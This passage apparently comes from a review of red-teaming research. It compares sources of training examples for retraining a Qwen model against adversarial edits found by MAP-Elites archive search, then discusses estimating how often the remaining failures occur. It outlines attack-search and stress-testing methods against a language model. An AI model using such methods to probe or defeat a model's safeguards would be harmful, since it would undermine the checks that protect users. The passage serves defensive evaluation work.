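The Rainbow Teaming study retrained a model only on prompts from its own archives, whereas Shihab and Afrin compared several sources of training examples. They collected failures on 53 maths problems, retrained the Qwen model on those failures, and attacked it again on 54 other problems.

| Source of the training examples | Problems with a failure after retraining |
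|---|---|
| No retraining | 8 of 54 |
| MAP-Elites archive (three runs) | 2, 3 and 4 of 54 |
| Random search (two runs) | 2 and 2 of 54 |
| Exhaustive search (two runs) | 2 and 2 of 54 |
| Only the most severe failures (two runs) | 2 and 2 of 54 |
| Correct solutions only (two runs) | 8 and 8 of 54 |

Training on failures clearly helped, but failures from the varied archive helped no more than those from other sources. They may even have helped slightly less, although a difference of one or two problems could easily be due to chance. The archive supplied 20 training examples and the other sources 13, so a lack of data doesn't explain the result.

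However, the experiment gave variety little opportunity to help. All the failures available for training came from one of the five families of edit, so the MAP-Elites archive could vary the size of the edits but not their family. The researchers therefore could not test whether training on several families protects against a new one. There was also little room for improvement, because only eight problems failed at the start and only two still failed after training on random failures.

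Retraining left some severe failures in place. With the MAP-Elites archive, the largest score rise fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, which is still more than half of the original rise. The retrained model ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more reliably, but its scores became less accurate as estimates of the probability that a solution is correct.

### How often the remaining failures occur

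None of these bounds gives the probability that a user will encounter a failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that finding an input that causes a failure doesn't establish how often the failure occurs. An archive might contain one prompt that causes a failure once in a thousand runs and another that causes one every time.

*STADS* (2018) treats software testing as the discovery of species and estimates the probability that the next test will reveal a new one. A common estimate is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. If five failure classes appear exactly once each in 1,000 random tests, the next test has about a 0.5% chance of revealing a new class.

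A tester can't apply this formula directly to an archive, because an archive keeps one elite per cell and discards the record of how often each kind appeared. A full log would restore the counts, but the tests would still not be a random sample. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the simple statistics assume independent tests from a fixed distribution, while a guided search chooses later tests based on earlier results, and it calls for methods to correct this bias. Until such methods are available, a tester can reserve part of the budget for random tests and calculate the estimate from those alone. That estimate applies to inputs like the random ones, so an attacker who searches for failures could still find a new class much sooner.
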